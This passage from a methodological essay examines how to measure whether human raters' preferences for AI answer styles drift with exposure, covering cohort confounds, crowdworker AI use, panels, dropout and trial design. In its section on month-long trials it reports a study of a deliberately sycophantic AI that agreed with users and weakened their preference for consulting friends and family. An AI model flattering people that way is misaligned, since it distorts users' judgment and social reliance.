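Collecting 8,100 verdicts would cost about $5,700, assuming three minutes per verdict and $14 an hour, the pay rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. That is cheap by the standards of AI research, but nobody seems to have published a study that re-rates old pairs of AI answers to look for drift.

### A precedent from synthetic speech

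The nearest equivalent is a study of computer-generated voices, *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?* (Cooper and Yamagishi, 2021). It collected recordings from competitions held between 2008 and 2020, along with some from a newer set of speech tools. In a single large test, 304 people rated 187 systems, including natural speech, on a five-point scale. Other listeners had originally rated each system alongside different competitors.

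The order of the systems hardly changed. Within each competition, the correlation between a system's original and new ratings was between 0.91 and 0.98. A system from 2010 was still among the five best synthetic voices. The ratings changed more, typically by 0.2 to 0.8 points depending on the competition. Ratings of individual recordings were also less stable than those of whole systems, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.87.

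This resembles what happened on Chatbot Arena in 2024, when voters rejected more answers but kept choosing the same winners. Cooper and Yamagishi attribute the change in ratings to context, since listeners heard each voice alongside a different set of voices. They also had Japanese listeners rate English speech and reduced the recordings to a common audio quality, so the change can't be attributed to changing standards.

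The stable order is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about small changes in taste. The systems ranged from poor to nearly human, and differences that large can keep a correlation above 0.9 even if listeners have come to care more about qualities such as a lively delivery. A shift of 2 or 3 points would show up mainly in comparisons between voices, or between answers, that are almost equal in quality.

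## Comparing raters recruited before and after chatbots became common

When researchers have an archive of answers rated again, they compare the judgments of two groups of people recruited years apart. The groups differ in how much AI text they have read, but also in age, training, pay and many other ways. In a cohort comparison, researchers try to make the groups alike in everything except exposure to AI text, or adjust for the differences that remain. The early raters have since been reading AI text too, so only their original ratings reflect the earlier standard.

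### Age, year and generation

Suppose raters of two ages judge the same stored pairs in 2022 and 2026, and pick the styled answer this often:

| Age | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 54% (born 1997) | 58% (born 2001) |
| 29 | 50% (born 1993) | 54% (born 1997) |

Two explanations fit all four numbers exactly. Everyone's taste may be drifting, with each calendar year adding one point to the styled answers' win rate and each year of age taking one off. Alternatively, nobody's taste may have changed, and people born a year later may like the style one point more. Raters born in 1997 pick the styled answer 54% of the time in both years, either because their taste stayed the same or because four years of ageing cancelled four years of drift.

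The obstacle is arithmetical. Birth year plus age gives the current year (ignoring birthdays), so nobody can vary one of the three while holding the other two constant. Let a, p and c be the effects of one more year of age, of calendar time and of birth year. The table fixes only two combinations:

a − c = −1 (older against younger raters in the same year)

p + c = +1 (raters of the same age in different years)

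In this model, a, c and p are the linear effects of a rater's age, birth year and the year of the rating. Adding any number to both a and c and subtracting it from p changes no prediction, so the data can only determine the combinations a + p and c − a. A larger sample measures these combinations more precisely but can't separate the three effects. This problem applies only to linear effects. If raters of every age had suddenly changed in the same year, yearly data would show it.

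To go further, the analyst has to assume something about ageing. Four years of ageing probably do little to a person's taste for bullet lists. If a lies between −0.2 and +0.2 points a year, so does p, because p equals −a in this example. Calendar time then accounts for at most 0.8 points over the four years, and nearly all the rise among 25-year-olds comes from generational differences in taste. This conclusion depends on the assumption about ageing.

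A company that recruits 25-year-olds every year needs only p + c, the rise from 54% to 58%, which it can measure directly. Separating p from c matters for finding out whether exposure changed people who already had settled tastes.

The same problem applies to the year a rater joined, the rater's experience and the current year. Counting only first votes, as the Arena study did for newcomers, holds experience at zero. But each rater then joins and votes in the same year, so a change in who joins looks the same as a change affecting everyone who votes that year.

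### Platforms, pay and instructions

Early and late cohorts often come from different recruitment sites. Many academic researchers moved from Amazon's Mechanical Turk to Prolific, another site for recruiting paid participants, because they worried about data quality. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, recruited Americans from both sites in the summer of 2025 with nearly the same entry requirements. The Mechanical Turk participants were younger and more willing to give advice about technology, and both traits plausibly go with more exposure to AI.

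Vetting matters even when raters are recruited from the same source. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of whether people and models can tell a singular "they" from a plural one, had to disregard 23 of 41 crowdworkers. Local students were more accurate than crowdworkers who described themselves as experts in English. If a 2022 study kept every rater and a 2026 study discarded half, their results would differ even if raters' preferences had not changed.

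The raters' countries and instructions can also differ. For example, Juzek and Ward's raters lived mostly in Africa, and Bharadwaj and colleagues told theirs to pay attention to formatting. A researcher who compared these two groups as before and after cohorts could not tell what caused any difference in their preferences.

### How much expertise matters

Raters' expertise can affect their preferences more than any drift researchers are likely to be looking for. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading US graduate writing programmes, who wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 award-winning authors. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, including 20 sample excerpts from each author.

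The same 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers from Prolific then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. No writer judged a pair containing their own work. In a second condition, the AI passages came from versions of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained further on the complete works of 30 of the authors.

For writing quality in the first condition, the odds ratio was 0.13 among the writers and 1.82 among the general readers. A value above 1 means that readers favoured the AI passage. Each ratio is the odds that a reader picks the AI passage divided by the odds that the reader picks the human one, so its square root gives the ordinary odds that the AI passage wins. Those odds are 0.36 for the writers and 1.35 for the general readers, which correspond to AI win rates of 27% and 57%. The same conversion reproduces the win rates that Chakrabarty and colleagues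 report for the second condition.

| AI passages and question | Writers choosing AI | General readers choosing AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted models, writing quality | 27% | 57% | 30 points |
| Prompted models, closeness to the author's style | 29% | 51% | 22 points |
| Further-trained models, writing quality | 58% | 70% | 12 points |
| Further-trained models, closeness to the author's style | 74% | 80% | 6 points |

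Suppose writers make up 30% of an early pool and 10% of a later one, and both pools judge the prompted models' passages for quality. The AI win rate goes from

0.3 × 27% + 0.7 × 57% = 48%

to

0.1 × 27% + 0.9 × 57% = 54%

The six-point difference looks like drift toward AI writing, even though no individual rater's preferences have changed. A shift of about seven percentage points in the mix of raters is enough to produce the two-point change that could matter in training.

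Literary training does not account for all of the 30-point gap. The writers were judging a contest they had competed in, and they earned $75 for ten quality comparisons, while the general readers earned about $15 an hour. With only 28 writers, the 95% interval for their 27% runs from about 20% to 35%. Imitating novelists is also very different from answering everyday questions.

The gap narrowed when further training removed habits the writers had penalised, such as clichés. The same change in the mix would then add only 2.4 points to the win rate for quality. An analyst therefore has to measure the gap on the pairs being compared and can't use a standard correction for expertise from another study.

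### Do individual raters share the crowd's taste?

Raters may differ in ways that a label such as "expert" doesn't capture. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) used an early release of Chatbot Arena votes to rank AI models separately for each of the 115 users, out of 13,383, who had voted at least 25 times. The average correlation between a user's ranking and the overall one was 0.04 with the Bradley-Terry model and 0.43 with Elo ratings, which are adjusted after every vote. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the overall ranking doesn't reflect most users' preferences.

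If so, reweighting a pool by age or country would achieve little, because many people within each group would disagree with one another. But the users may have cast too few votes to show what they prefer. They averaged 59 prompts each, spread over 20 models, so each user saw each model about six times. Even if all users had the same taste and the models' true scores had a standard deviation of 100 points, rankings based on so few votes would correlate with the true order at only about 0.5.

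The difference between the two methods also suggests noise. Both used the same votes, so users' tastes can't explain why one gives 0.04 and the other 0.43. Bradley-Terry handles such sparse data badly because an AI model that won or lost all of its few votes gets an extreme score. Each user's Elo scores start equal and change only with that user's votes, so the agreement with the overall ranking has to come from the votes. This contradicts Gârbacea and colleagues' suggestion that Elo smooths individual rankings toward the overall one.

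There is some evidence of real differences. A program given users' topics and writing style predicted their Elo scores with 35% less error than a guess based on the average user. However, the researchers tested it on only 18 users and chose the settings that worked best on those same 18, which exaggerates the improvement.

A better test would be to split each user's votes at random into two halves. If the halves agree with each other more than with other people's votes, the user has a distinct taste. For a drift study, the analyst should apply this test to the style weight, pooling information across users because 25 votes from one user would give a noisy estimate. Reweighting by a trait such as age helps only to the extent that the trait predicts the style weight.

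### Looking for people without exposure

People who still avoid chatbots might stand in for raters recruited before chatbots became common. Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the share of users rose from a third in 2024 to about half in February 2026, although the wording of the question changed. The Next Web (2026) gives Pew's figure for non-users as 51%. Non-users are presumably much rarer among people who are paid to rate AI answers online than in the general population.

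Some people who don't use chatbots still read AI text. *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* (Southern, 2026) reports that 60% of US adults read AI summaries in search results. Since only 49% use chatbots, at least 11% of adults read these summaries without using a chatbot, which is more than a fifth of non-users.

Non-users are also self-selected. Pew Research Center's *Majority of Americans 50 and older don’t use chatbots* (2026) reports that they are more common among older people, and The Next Web notes that 60% of them cite lack of interest. Some may avoid chatbots because they dislike how chatbots write, in which case their lack of exposure is a result of their taste, not its cause.

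Comparing raters by how much they use chatbots has the same problem, and following the groups over time can make it worse. Suppose 40% of adults like model style and pick answers in that style 65% of the time, the other 60% pick them 50% of the time, and nobody's taste changes. Suppose also that people who like the style take up chatbots sooner, so that 55% of them use one in 2024 and 70% in 2026, compared with 18% and 35% of the others.

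| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who use chatbots | 33% | 49% |
| Styled answers' win rate among users | 60.1% | 58.6% |
| Styled answers' win rate among non-users | 54.0% | 53.5% |
| Styled answers' win rate among all adults | 56.0% | 56.0% |

Users favour the style by five or six points more than non-users, although using chatbots has no effect on taste. Both groups also seem to come to like the style less. The people who started using chatbots between the two years liked the style less than existing users but more than the remaining non-users, so their switch from one group to the other lowered both averages.

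Assigning people to use AI avoids self-selection. In one study that did this, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants talked with an AI daily for a month about topics the researchers had assigned. The share who would choose a human for sharing personal matters fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants edited AI drafts to match their own style and afterwards reported being more likely to use AI where personal style matters. These results concern whom people want to talk to and how they want to write, both of which could change without affecting which answers they pick in a comparison pair.

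A ban can also change raters' exposure to chatbots, whether or not they like the chatbots' style. In April 2023 ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks, after the country's data protection authority objected to how OpenAI handled personal data. An analyst could subtract the change in French raters' preferences over those weeks from the change in Italian raters' preferences, assuming that both would otherwise have changed by the same amount. But four weeks is too short to detect a gradual drift. If raters drift by two points in four years, they drift by about 0.04 points in a month, and detecting that would take more than 20 million votes in each group.

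A longer gap in chatbot access between countries would give exposure more time to affect raters' preferences, but countries with such gaps also differ in language, schooling and local alternatives. For example, OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in mainland China, but people there have Chinese chatbots.

### Raters who hand the job to AI

Some verdicts in a late cohort may be AI-generated. *Crowd workers widely use LLMs for text production* estimated in 2023 that 33–46% of Mechanical Turk workers had used a language model for a summarising task. More recent figures vary widely by platform. Xu and Malkin ran the same short survey on two sites in July and August 2025, and found signs of AI use in 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk.

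A larger study, *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, puts the share at about 9% of 928 Prolific participants between May and July 2025, despite measures to deter chatbot use. Fully automated participants seem to be rarer. Phelim Bradley, chief executive of Prolific, which has an interest in the result, reports that a test of 5,200 participants on ten platforms detected rates of 1% or less on every platform except Mechanical Turk.

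Professional raters also use AI to do their work. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that contractors working on OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI. Another contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one.

Nearly all these measurements rely on typed answers, while a verdict on a comparison pair is a single click. What AI users do with such clicks makes a large difference. Suppose people pick the list version of an answer 60% of the time, and 9% of the late cohort pass the choice to a chatbot that picks it 89.5% of the time, as the automated judges of Bharadwaj and colleagues did. The win rate rises to

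0.91 × 60% + 0.09 × 89.5% = 62.7%

If those 9% click at random instead, it falls to 59.1%. So AI use can imitate drift in either direction.

Some suspected AI users in Xu and Malkin's study may have been clicking carelessly. Only 67.4% of them passed a multiple-choice comprehension check, compared with 90.9% of the other participants, even though all three chatbots the researchers tested answered it correctly. The suspected users may have used a chatbot only for the questions that required writing. But they also gave significantly different answers to six of nine opinion questions, and the researchers can't tell whether chatbot use or indiscriminate clicking caused the differences.

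AI suggestions can influence raters even when the raters make the final decision. In *ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?*, Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues (2026) had the same annotators label comments about housing, first unaided and then by correcting a model's labels. In the second round, the annotators agreed with one another much more, and the distribution of labels shifted. Higher agreement among raters recruited later may therefore mean that they consulted similar models.

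The best way to detect AI use is to look at behaviour. Xu and Malkin flagged people who copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, or who pasted something into every open question. Response speed didn't help identify AI users, since suspected users took longer, if anything. A rating study can ask raters to type a reason for their choice on a few pairs and, with their consent, record their keystrokes. It should put those pairs at the end, because giving reasons may change how people choose, and the early cohort may not have been asked for reasons.

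A drift study should not exclude people because their comments sound like AI. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed researchers about AI-written responses in crowdsourced data for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026). Of the 44 who had noticed such responses, 28 named an AI-like writing style as a sign. But some people now write that way without AI help. Removing them would exclude the raters most likely to have come to prefer the style, and would hide the drift the study is meant to measure.

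Efforts to stop participants from using AI work only partly. Xu and Malkin flagged none of the 50 Prolific participants they asked not to use AI, and four of 50 who weren't asked, but this difference could be due to chance. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced AI use, but at least 27.5% of participants may still have used it, and 29.4% gave useless answers such as "yes" to an open question. Pay may also affect AI use. *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets* (Kuruvila, Naidu and Song, 2026) is a registered trial of how payments and bonuses affect AI use in online surveys.

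### What adjustment can repair

An analyst can match each late rater with an early one of the same age, country, education and platform, and drop those without a counterpart. Reweighting keeps everyone but counts some raters more than others:

weight = group's share of the early cohort / group's share of the late cohort

In the example with writers and general readers, each writer in the late pool gets a weight of 0.30 / 0.10 = 3, and each general reader gets 0.70 / 0.90 = 0.78. These weights bring the win rate from 54% back to 48%, which removes the false drift. However, uneven weights reduce precision, so 1,000 raters weighted this way provide about as much information as 690 weighted equally.

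Both methods can adjust only for recorded traits, and most archives of AI ratings contain few or none. Weighting also cannot restore a group that is missing from the late cohort. The adjustment should leave out chatbot use. No early rater had used ChatGPT, so matching on it would reduce the late cohort to people who avoid chatbots and remove the exposure whose effect the study is meant to measure.

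Test pairs rated by both groups can reveal differences between the raters that nobody recorded. As in a re-rating study, archived pairs with one clearly better answer show whether the late raters are less careful or less skilled. The two answers in each pair should be almost identical in style, so that exposure to model style hardly affects the verdicts. Equal scores suggest that the groups are similarly careful and skilled, but provide little evidence about their taste.

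When the early and later raters came from different platforms, researchers can have current raters from both platforms judge the same pairs, then subtract the gap between them from the measured change. This assumes the gap was the same in the early period, which is hard to believe for Mechanical Turk. Most of its current workers showed signs of AI use in Xu and Malkin's survey, so they are a poor guide to its workers in 2021.

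Researchers who start now can avoid many of these problems by recruiting new raters every year through the same platform, with the same pay, instructions and age quotas, and having each person judge the same stored pairs once. By 2030 they could measure how much new recruits' preferences differed from those of the 2026 recruits, but not how the same people would have judged if they had never read AI text, because almost every recruit in every year would already have read some.

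## Following the same raters and varying what they read

Researchers who recruit new raters every year can measure how each group differs from the last, but not whether any individual rater's taste has changed. To measure that, they need the same raters to judge comparison pairs repeatedly over months or years. To find out whether reading AI text caused any change, they also have to control what those raters read.

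### Setting up a panel

The panel should include both people who rarely use chatbots and people who use them all day. Researchers should record age, country, education and recruitment site at the start so they can later check which kinds of people have left.

The next step is to measure chatbot use, preferably from usage logs that members agree to share, because logs reveal things that people fail to report. In the month-long trial in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, OpenAI's records showed that 29 people told to use voice had typed instead. Where logs are unavailable, the questionnaire in *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) is a reasonable substitute. It covers how often people use chatbots for each of five purposes, whether they mainly use text or voice, and whether they adjust the chatbot's tone. Voice and tone matter because someone who only listens to answers never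 sees a bullet list, and someone who has asked for a terse chatbot may see few. Members should also report how much AI text they read elsewhere, such as in search results.

In each wave, perhaps every six months, members judge a fixed core of pairs with matched content, along with some fresh pairs. Researchers should write all the pairs before the first wave and randomly assign each one to the core or to a later wave, so that the fresh sets are about equally difficult.

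For every pair, panel members choose the better answer and separately say whether each answer is good enough. Both judgments are necessary because members' threshold for "good enough" may move more than the weight they give to style, just as patients' standards for rating their own health can change (response shift). Repeating a few pairs within a wave measures test-retest agreement.

### Comparing raters with themselves

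The analysis gives each rater a personal baseline:

chance of picking the styled answer = rater's baseline + pair's baseline + d × years since the first wave

Suppose one member picks styled answers 70% of the time in the first year and 72% in the second, while another goes from 50% to 52%. Both moved 2 points, so d is 2 points a year. It would still be 2 if the panel contained many more people like the first member, because the baselines account for stable differences between people, which is how the method removes pool change. The Arena study used the same approach to show that rejections rose within individual voters.

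Personal baselines are especially useful when raters disagree. Chakrabarty and colleagues found almost no agreement among general readers about which passage was better written (0.08, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.41 among trained writers. Such disagreement does little harm in a panel if each reader has a consistent taste, but a lot if readers choose almost at random. The repeated pairs will show how consistent each reader is.

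The model cannot separate gradual drift from an event that affects everyone at once. If newspapers mock bullet points the week before the second wave, many members may turn against them, and d will fall. Adding waves or spreading each one over several weeks will help, but adding members won't, because they all read the same news.

More waves also help detect a change that later reverses. In science and technology podcasts, Yakura and colleagues found that use of "delve" was 44% above its comparison series 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and later 15% below it. If taste followed a similar path, a panel with only a first and a last wave would miss the rise.

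### When rating changes the rater

As panel members rate more pairs, they may get better at finding errors, notice that many pairs differ only in formatting, or get bored. Something like this may have happened on Chatbot Arena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* found that rejections by the same voters rose by 1.90 points a month, or 1.50 after adjusting for the number of votes each person had already cast. About a fifth of the rise was therefore associated with voting experience.

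Members may also come to like particular answers because they have seen them before. In *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings*, people rated artworks from an earlier session 3.4 on average and new ones 3.2. In an experiment from *The Contribution of Attention to the Mere Exposure Effect*, 24 participants also preferred advertising images they had already seen. But in one experiment from *When Challenging Art Gets Liked*, 24 people who had viewed portraits for half a second at a time liked them no better afterwards. Because the effect varies so much, a study has to measure it rather than subtract a standard correction.

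At each wave, a new group of raters judges the core pairs, which they have never seen. The table shows where the win rate of the styled answers would change.

| What changed | Panel, core pairs | Panel, fresh pairs | New raters, core pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members became familiar with the core pairs | Changes | No change | No change |
| Members got practice at judging | Changes | Changes | No change |
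| Raters' taste drifted | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| New raters are a different kind of people | No change | No change | Changes |

Suppose the panel picked styled answers 50% of the time in the first wave and 55% in the second, for core and fresh pairs alike, while new raters in the second wave picked them 53% of the time. If the new raters would have matched the original members in the first wave, 3 points of the rise are drift and 2 are practice. That assumption brings back all the problems of comparing cohorts.

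### When raters leave

Suppose a panel starts with 500 heavy chatbot users, who pick the styled answer 60% of the time, and 500 light users, who pick it 50% of the time. The average is 55%. By the last wave, 400 heavy users and 250 light users remain, and the average is

(400 × 60% + 250 × 50%) / 650 = 56.2%

The panel appears to have moved 1.2 points toward model style, although no rater's preferences have changed. Comparing each remaining rater with their own earlier ratings correctly shows no change. Counting each remaining heavy user 1.25 times and each remaining light user twice also corrects the error, returning the average to 55%.

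Comparing raters with themselves doesn't help if the people who leave have changed differently from those who stay. Suppose heavy users move 4 points toward the style and light users 4 points away from it, so that the true average change is zero. With the same dropout, the remaining members show an average change of

(400 × 4 − 250 × 4) / 650 = +0.9 points

Weighting by chatbot use corrects the error in this example too, but only because the researchers recorded chatbot use. If people leave because they have come to dislike bullet points, the first wave may contain no data that predicts their leaving. A study can still report how large the error could be. For example, if 10% of members are missing and their taste changed by 20 points more than everyone else's, the estimated average change is off by 2 points.

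### Why exposure has to be assigned

Frequent users of AI seem to react differently to its writing. In *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (2025), people who used AI writing tools every day felt more comfortable reading generated text than less frequent users did, although frequency of use accounted for less than 1% of the variation in comfort. Self-selection could explain the difference, as in any comparison of users with non-users.

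A panel makes the order of events clearer but doesn't establish what caused them. Someone who starts an office job may begin to use chatbots and also come to appreciate tidy summaries, because both are useful at work. That person's chatbot use and preference for tidy summaries would increase together even if neither affected the other.

Random assignment solves this problem. If researchers decide by lot who reads model-style text, the groups are alike on average in every respect, including those nobody thought to measure. News and new chatbots reach both groups equally. The effect of the reading is then

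change in the group that read model style − change in the group that did not

### What month-long trials have shown

Researchers have run several randomised trials in which people used a chatbot for weeks. In the 28-day trial from *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and the researchers assigned them to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose to discuss personal matters with an AI and, in a separate question, with a human. The trial had 981 participants and more than 300,000 messages, according to an earlier report on the same people, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025).

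| Assigned topics | Would choose AI, before → after | Would choose a human, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Own choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The non-personal group also used ChatGPT for a month, so using it was not enough to change this preference. The topics people discussed with it seem to have mattered.

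The first column, however, shows that the groups already differed before the trial, when 31.6% of one and 20.2% of another would choose an AI. If the three groups were about the same size, chance would produce differences this large only about four times in a thousand. Selective dropout is one possible reason, because the researchers enrolled 2,539 people but analysed 981, excluding those who missed tasks or surveys. Participants may also have known their topic when they answered the first survey. The analysis adjusts for people's first answers, but it can't correct the bias that would arise if people who disliked discussing personal matters with an AI quit the personal group.

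Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of a flattering AI in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. They recruited 1,400 US adults and analysed data from 1,364. Some participants had twelve conversations about personal dilemmas over three weeks with an AI that agreed with them (the flattery group), stayed neutral or challenged them. A control group used no assigned AI. Participants were generally more inclined to take such problems to friends and family than to the AI, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the flattery group than in the neutral group, a small effect (0.19 standard deviations). The difference appeared early and lasted all three weeks. The flattery group also felt increasingly understood by the AI, while their other ratings of the conversations stayed flat or fell slightly.

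The trial's first survey asked about "an AI chatbot" in general and the later ones asked about the participant's own assigned chatbot, so comparing the answers doesn't measure how far anyone moved from their starting point. Dropout was 15.7% in the AI groups and 10% in the control group. Ibrahim and colleagues report no significant difference in dropout, but their test statistic fits a comparison of three groups, presumably the three AI groups. If the four groups were equally large, the gap between the AI groups and the control group is too big to be chance. It may be partly because the AI groups had to finish twelve sessions and the control group only two surveys. The gap doesn't affect the comparison between flattery and neutrality.

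Neither trial measured preferences in writing style. In the first, every group used ChatGPT, and the outcome was whom people would talk to. In the second, every AI had the same instructions about tone and formatting.

The closest thing to a trial of whether exposure changes raters' preferences is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers created five versions of Meta's Llama model, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship, by shifting its internal activations by set amounts. Each of 2,028 UK adults talked to one version every weekday for four weeks and rated it from 0 to 100 after each conversation.

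At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session the gap had narrowed to 4 points, because ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points a session while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19. Dropout is unlikely to explain the narrowing, since 91% of those who began the conversations reached the last session and the rate didn't differ between versions. Ratings of helpfulness hardly differed between warm and cold versions and stayed stable.

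This is evidence that a manner can lose its appeal with exposure, and that people can come to like a less appealing one more. But each participant rated only one version, so the result concerns absolute ratings. Someone who had grown used to the warm version might still have chosen it over the cold one if shown both. Warmer versions also flattered users more, so the versions differed in more than manner. And although the warm versions became less engaging, people who used them ended the month more inclined to seek AI companionship than people who used the cold ones. How much people enjoy a style and how much they want it are evidently separate outcomes, and neither can replace a measure of which of two answers they would choose.

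### Experiments on exposure to AI text

No published experiment seems to have assigned people to read AI text repeatedly and then measured which style of answer they preferred. The closest experiments mostly measure what people write or say.

The experiment by Yakura and colleagues has the most useful design. Participants played a picture-guessing game with an AI that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures aloud without the AI, and they favoured the synonym it had used. Since everyone played the same game with the same AI, only its choice of words can explain this preference. A style experiment could likewise have everyone read AI answers and randomly vary which stylistic features those answers contain.

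Other results are weaker or point the other way. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), 47 people wrote texts that were slightly more like an AI's suggestion when they had seen it, but they may have borrowed from it. *Mind the Style* (2026) found that people who talked to a friendly or a direct chatbot did not broadly adopt its style or vocabulary, though their use of some categories of words did move together with the chatbot's. People can also deliberately move away from AI style. In *Machine Speech, Human Speech*, Mezeklieva (2026) had participants take turns editing news articles to make them read as more human than an AI's version, and they kept finding new ways to do it. Because they were instructed to do this, the experiment doesn't show that exposure to AI style makes people want to avoid it.

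Research on other kinds of exposure also leaves open whether exposure to a style would raise or lower raters' preference for it. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* cites studies in which repetition made people like faces, vegetables and smells more, and others in which people stopped noticing a repeated stimulus. A style experiment should therefore test for both increases and decreases in preference.

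### Designing the missing experiment

An experiment on style could randomly assign people to spend four weeks reading answers in model style, the same answers in plain style, or answers that people wrote before ChatGPT's release. The first two groups can read identical content because a program can add or remove most of the formatting. The human answers will differ in content, so independent judges should first confirm that they are as correct and useful as the AI answers. Comparing the first two groups isolates the effect of style. Any further difference in the third group comes from other traits of AI text or from differences in content.

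If participants ask their own questions, they could undo their assignment by asking the chatbot to change its style, so the chatbot needs to resist such requests. When Kirk and colleagues simulated users who asked a chatbot to change its manner, models whose manner was set by written instructions shifted by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than 0.25. For formatting, a program that restyles every answer after the model has written it is enough. A short comprehension question after each text will confirm that participants are reading.

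All groups judge the same stored pairs before the four weeks, right after them and about six months later. The last round tests whether any effect has faded or grown. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed moral scenarios with a chatbot that tried to shift their judgments. The shifts were 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations right after the conversations and 1.0 to 2.1 two weeks later. Deliberate persuasion is a much stronger treatment than reading formatted answers, so this result supports measuring again after a delay but doesn't indicate how large an effect to expect here.

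The first round of judgments may itself make people pay attention to formatting. To check, researchers can have a random quarter of each group skip it. If these people judge the later pairs like the rest of their group, the first round did not affect the later judgments.

Participants shouldn't know the study is about style. Researchers can truthfully tell them it is about how people use short explanations. At the end, researchers should ask participants what they think the study was testing, then explain its full purpose. *The Contribution of Attention to the Mere Exposure Effect* excluded the one person in its first experiment who had guessed the purpose. In a style experiment, people who read heavily formatted text may guess the purpose more often, and excluding them would make the groups unequal. The main analysis should therefore include everyone, and a second analysis should leave out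 those who guessed.

The pairs shouldn't reveal who wrote the answers. Haverals and Martin found a preference for text attributed to a human author, and it persisted even when they excluded people who knew Queneau's book.

Reading AI text may also teach people to recognise it without changing how much they like it. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) reports a Villanova University study in which participants who were more familiar with AI seemed better at telling whether AI had written a story. If the group that reads model-style text starts choosing it less often, they could dislike the style, or they could be marking it down because they now recognise it as AI-written. As in a drift study, telling a random half of each group that both answers come from AI would help to separate these explanations.

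### How many raters are enough

Suppose the aim is an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point change in the styled answers' win rate when each person serves as their own comparison. The number of raters needed is about

7.85 × (SD of individual changes / 3)²

where SD is the standard deviation, in percentage points. The constant comes from the 80% chance and the usual 5% significance level. As a check, *Where does the bias begin?* reports that 65 people were enough to detect a change of 0.35 standard deviations, and the formula gives 64.

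Individual changes vary for two reasons. One is noise. With a test-retest agreement of 68%, a rater reverses 32% of verdicts by chance, so a win rate based on 20 pairs changes by chance with a standard deviation of

√(0.32 / 20) = 12.6 points

The other source of variation is real differences in how much people's tastes change. Nobody has measured this for style, so we assume a standard deviation of 10 points. The two sources together give a standard deviation of √(12.6² + 10²) = 16.1 points, so the panel needs about 230 people.

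| Pairs per rater in each wave | Raters in a panel | Raters per group in an experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 370 | 730 |
| 20 | 230 | 450 |
| 40 | 160 | 310 |
| 80 | 120 | 240 |

An experiment needs twice as many people in each group as a study that measures the change in a single group, because it subtracts one group's change from another's and both are uncertain. Giving each rater more pairs to judge helps less and less, since it reduces the noise in each rater's results but not the real differences between raters. It also takes more of their time, which may increase dropout. The pairs should come from a large pool, with different raters judging different ones, or the result may depend on a few unusual pairs.

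Measuring the effect of practice needs more raters, because new raters have no earlier verdicts of their own to compare against. If style preferences have a standard deviation of 15 points across people and each rater judges 40 pairs, detecting a 3-point difference between two groups of new raters takes about 500 people per group.

If each rater judges 20 pairs per wave and 20% drop out, a three-group experiment needs about 1,700 recruits. Three waves of judging and twenty ten-minute reading sessions per person would cost about $150,000, at the earlier figures of three minutes per verdict and $14 an hour.

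The bigger difficulty is that the dose is small. Twenty ten-minute sessions add up to little more than three hours of reading. Someone who already reads AI text for half an hour a day gets about fifteen hours of it in a month, so the experiment would raise their exposure by only about a fifth. Even if the groups didn't differ afterwards, years of daily reading could still have an effect. Recruiting people who seldom read AI text would make the relative increase larger. Alternatively, volunteers could be randomly assigned to plain or model style and install a browser extension that restyles their own chatbots' answers accordingly for six months or a year.
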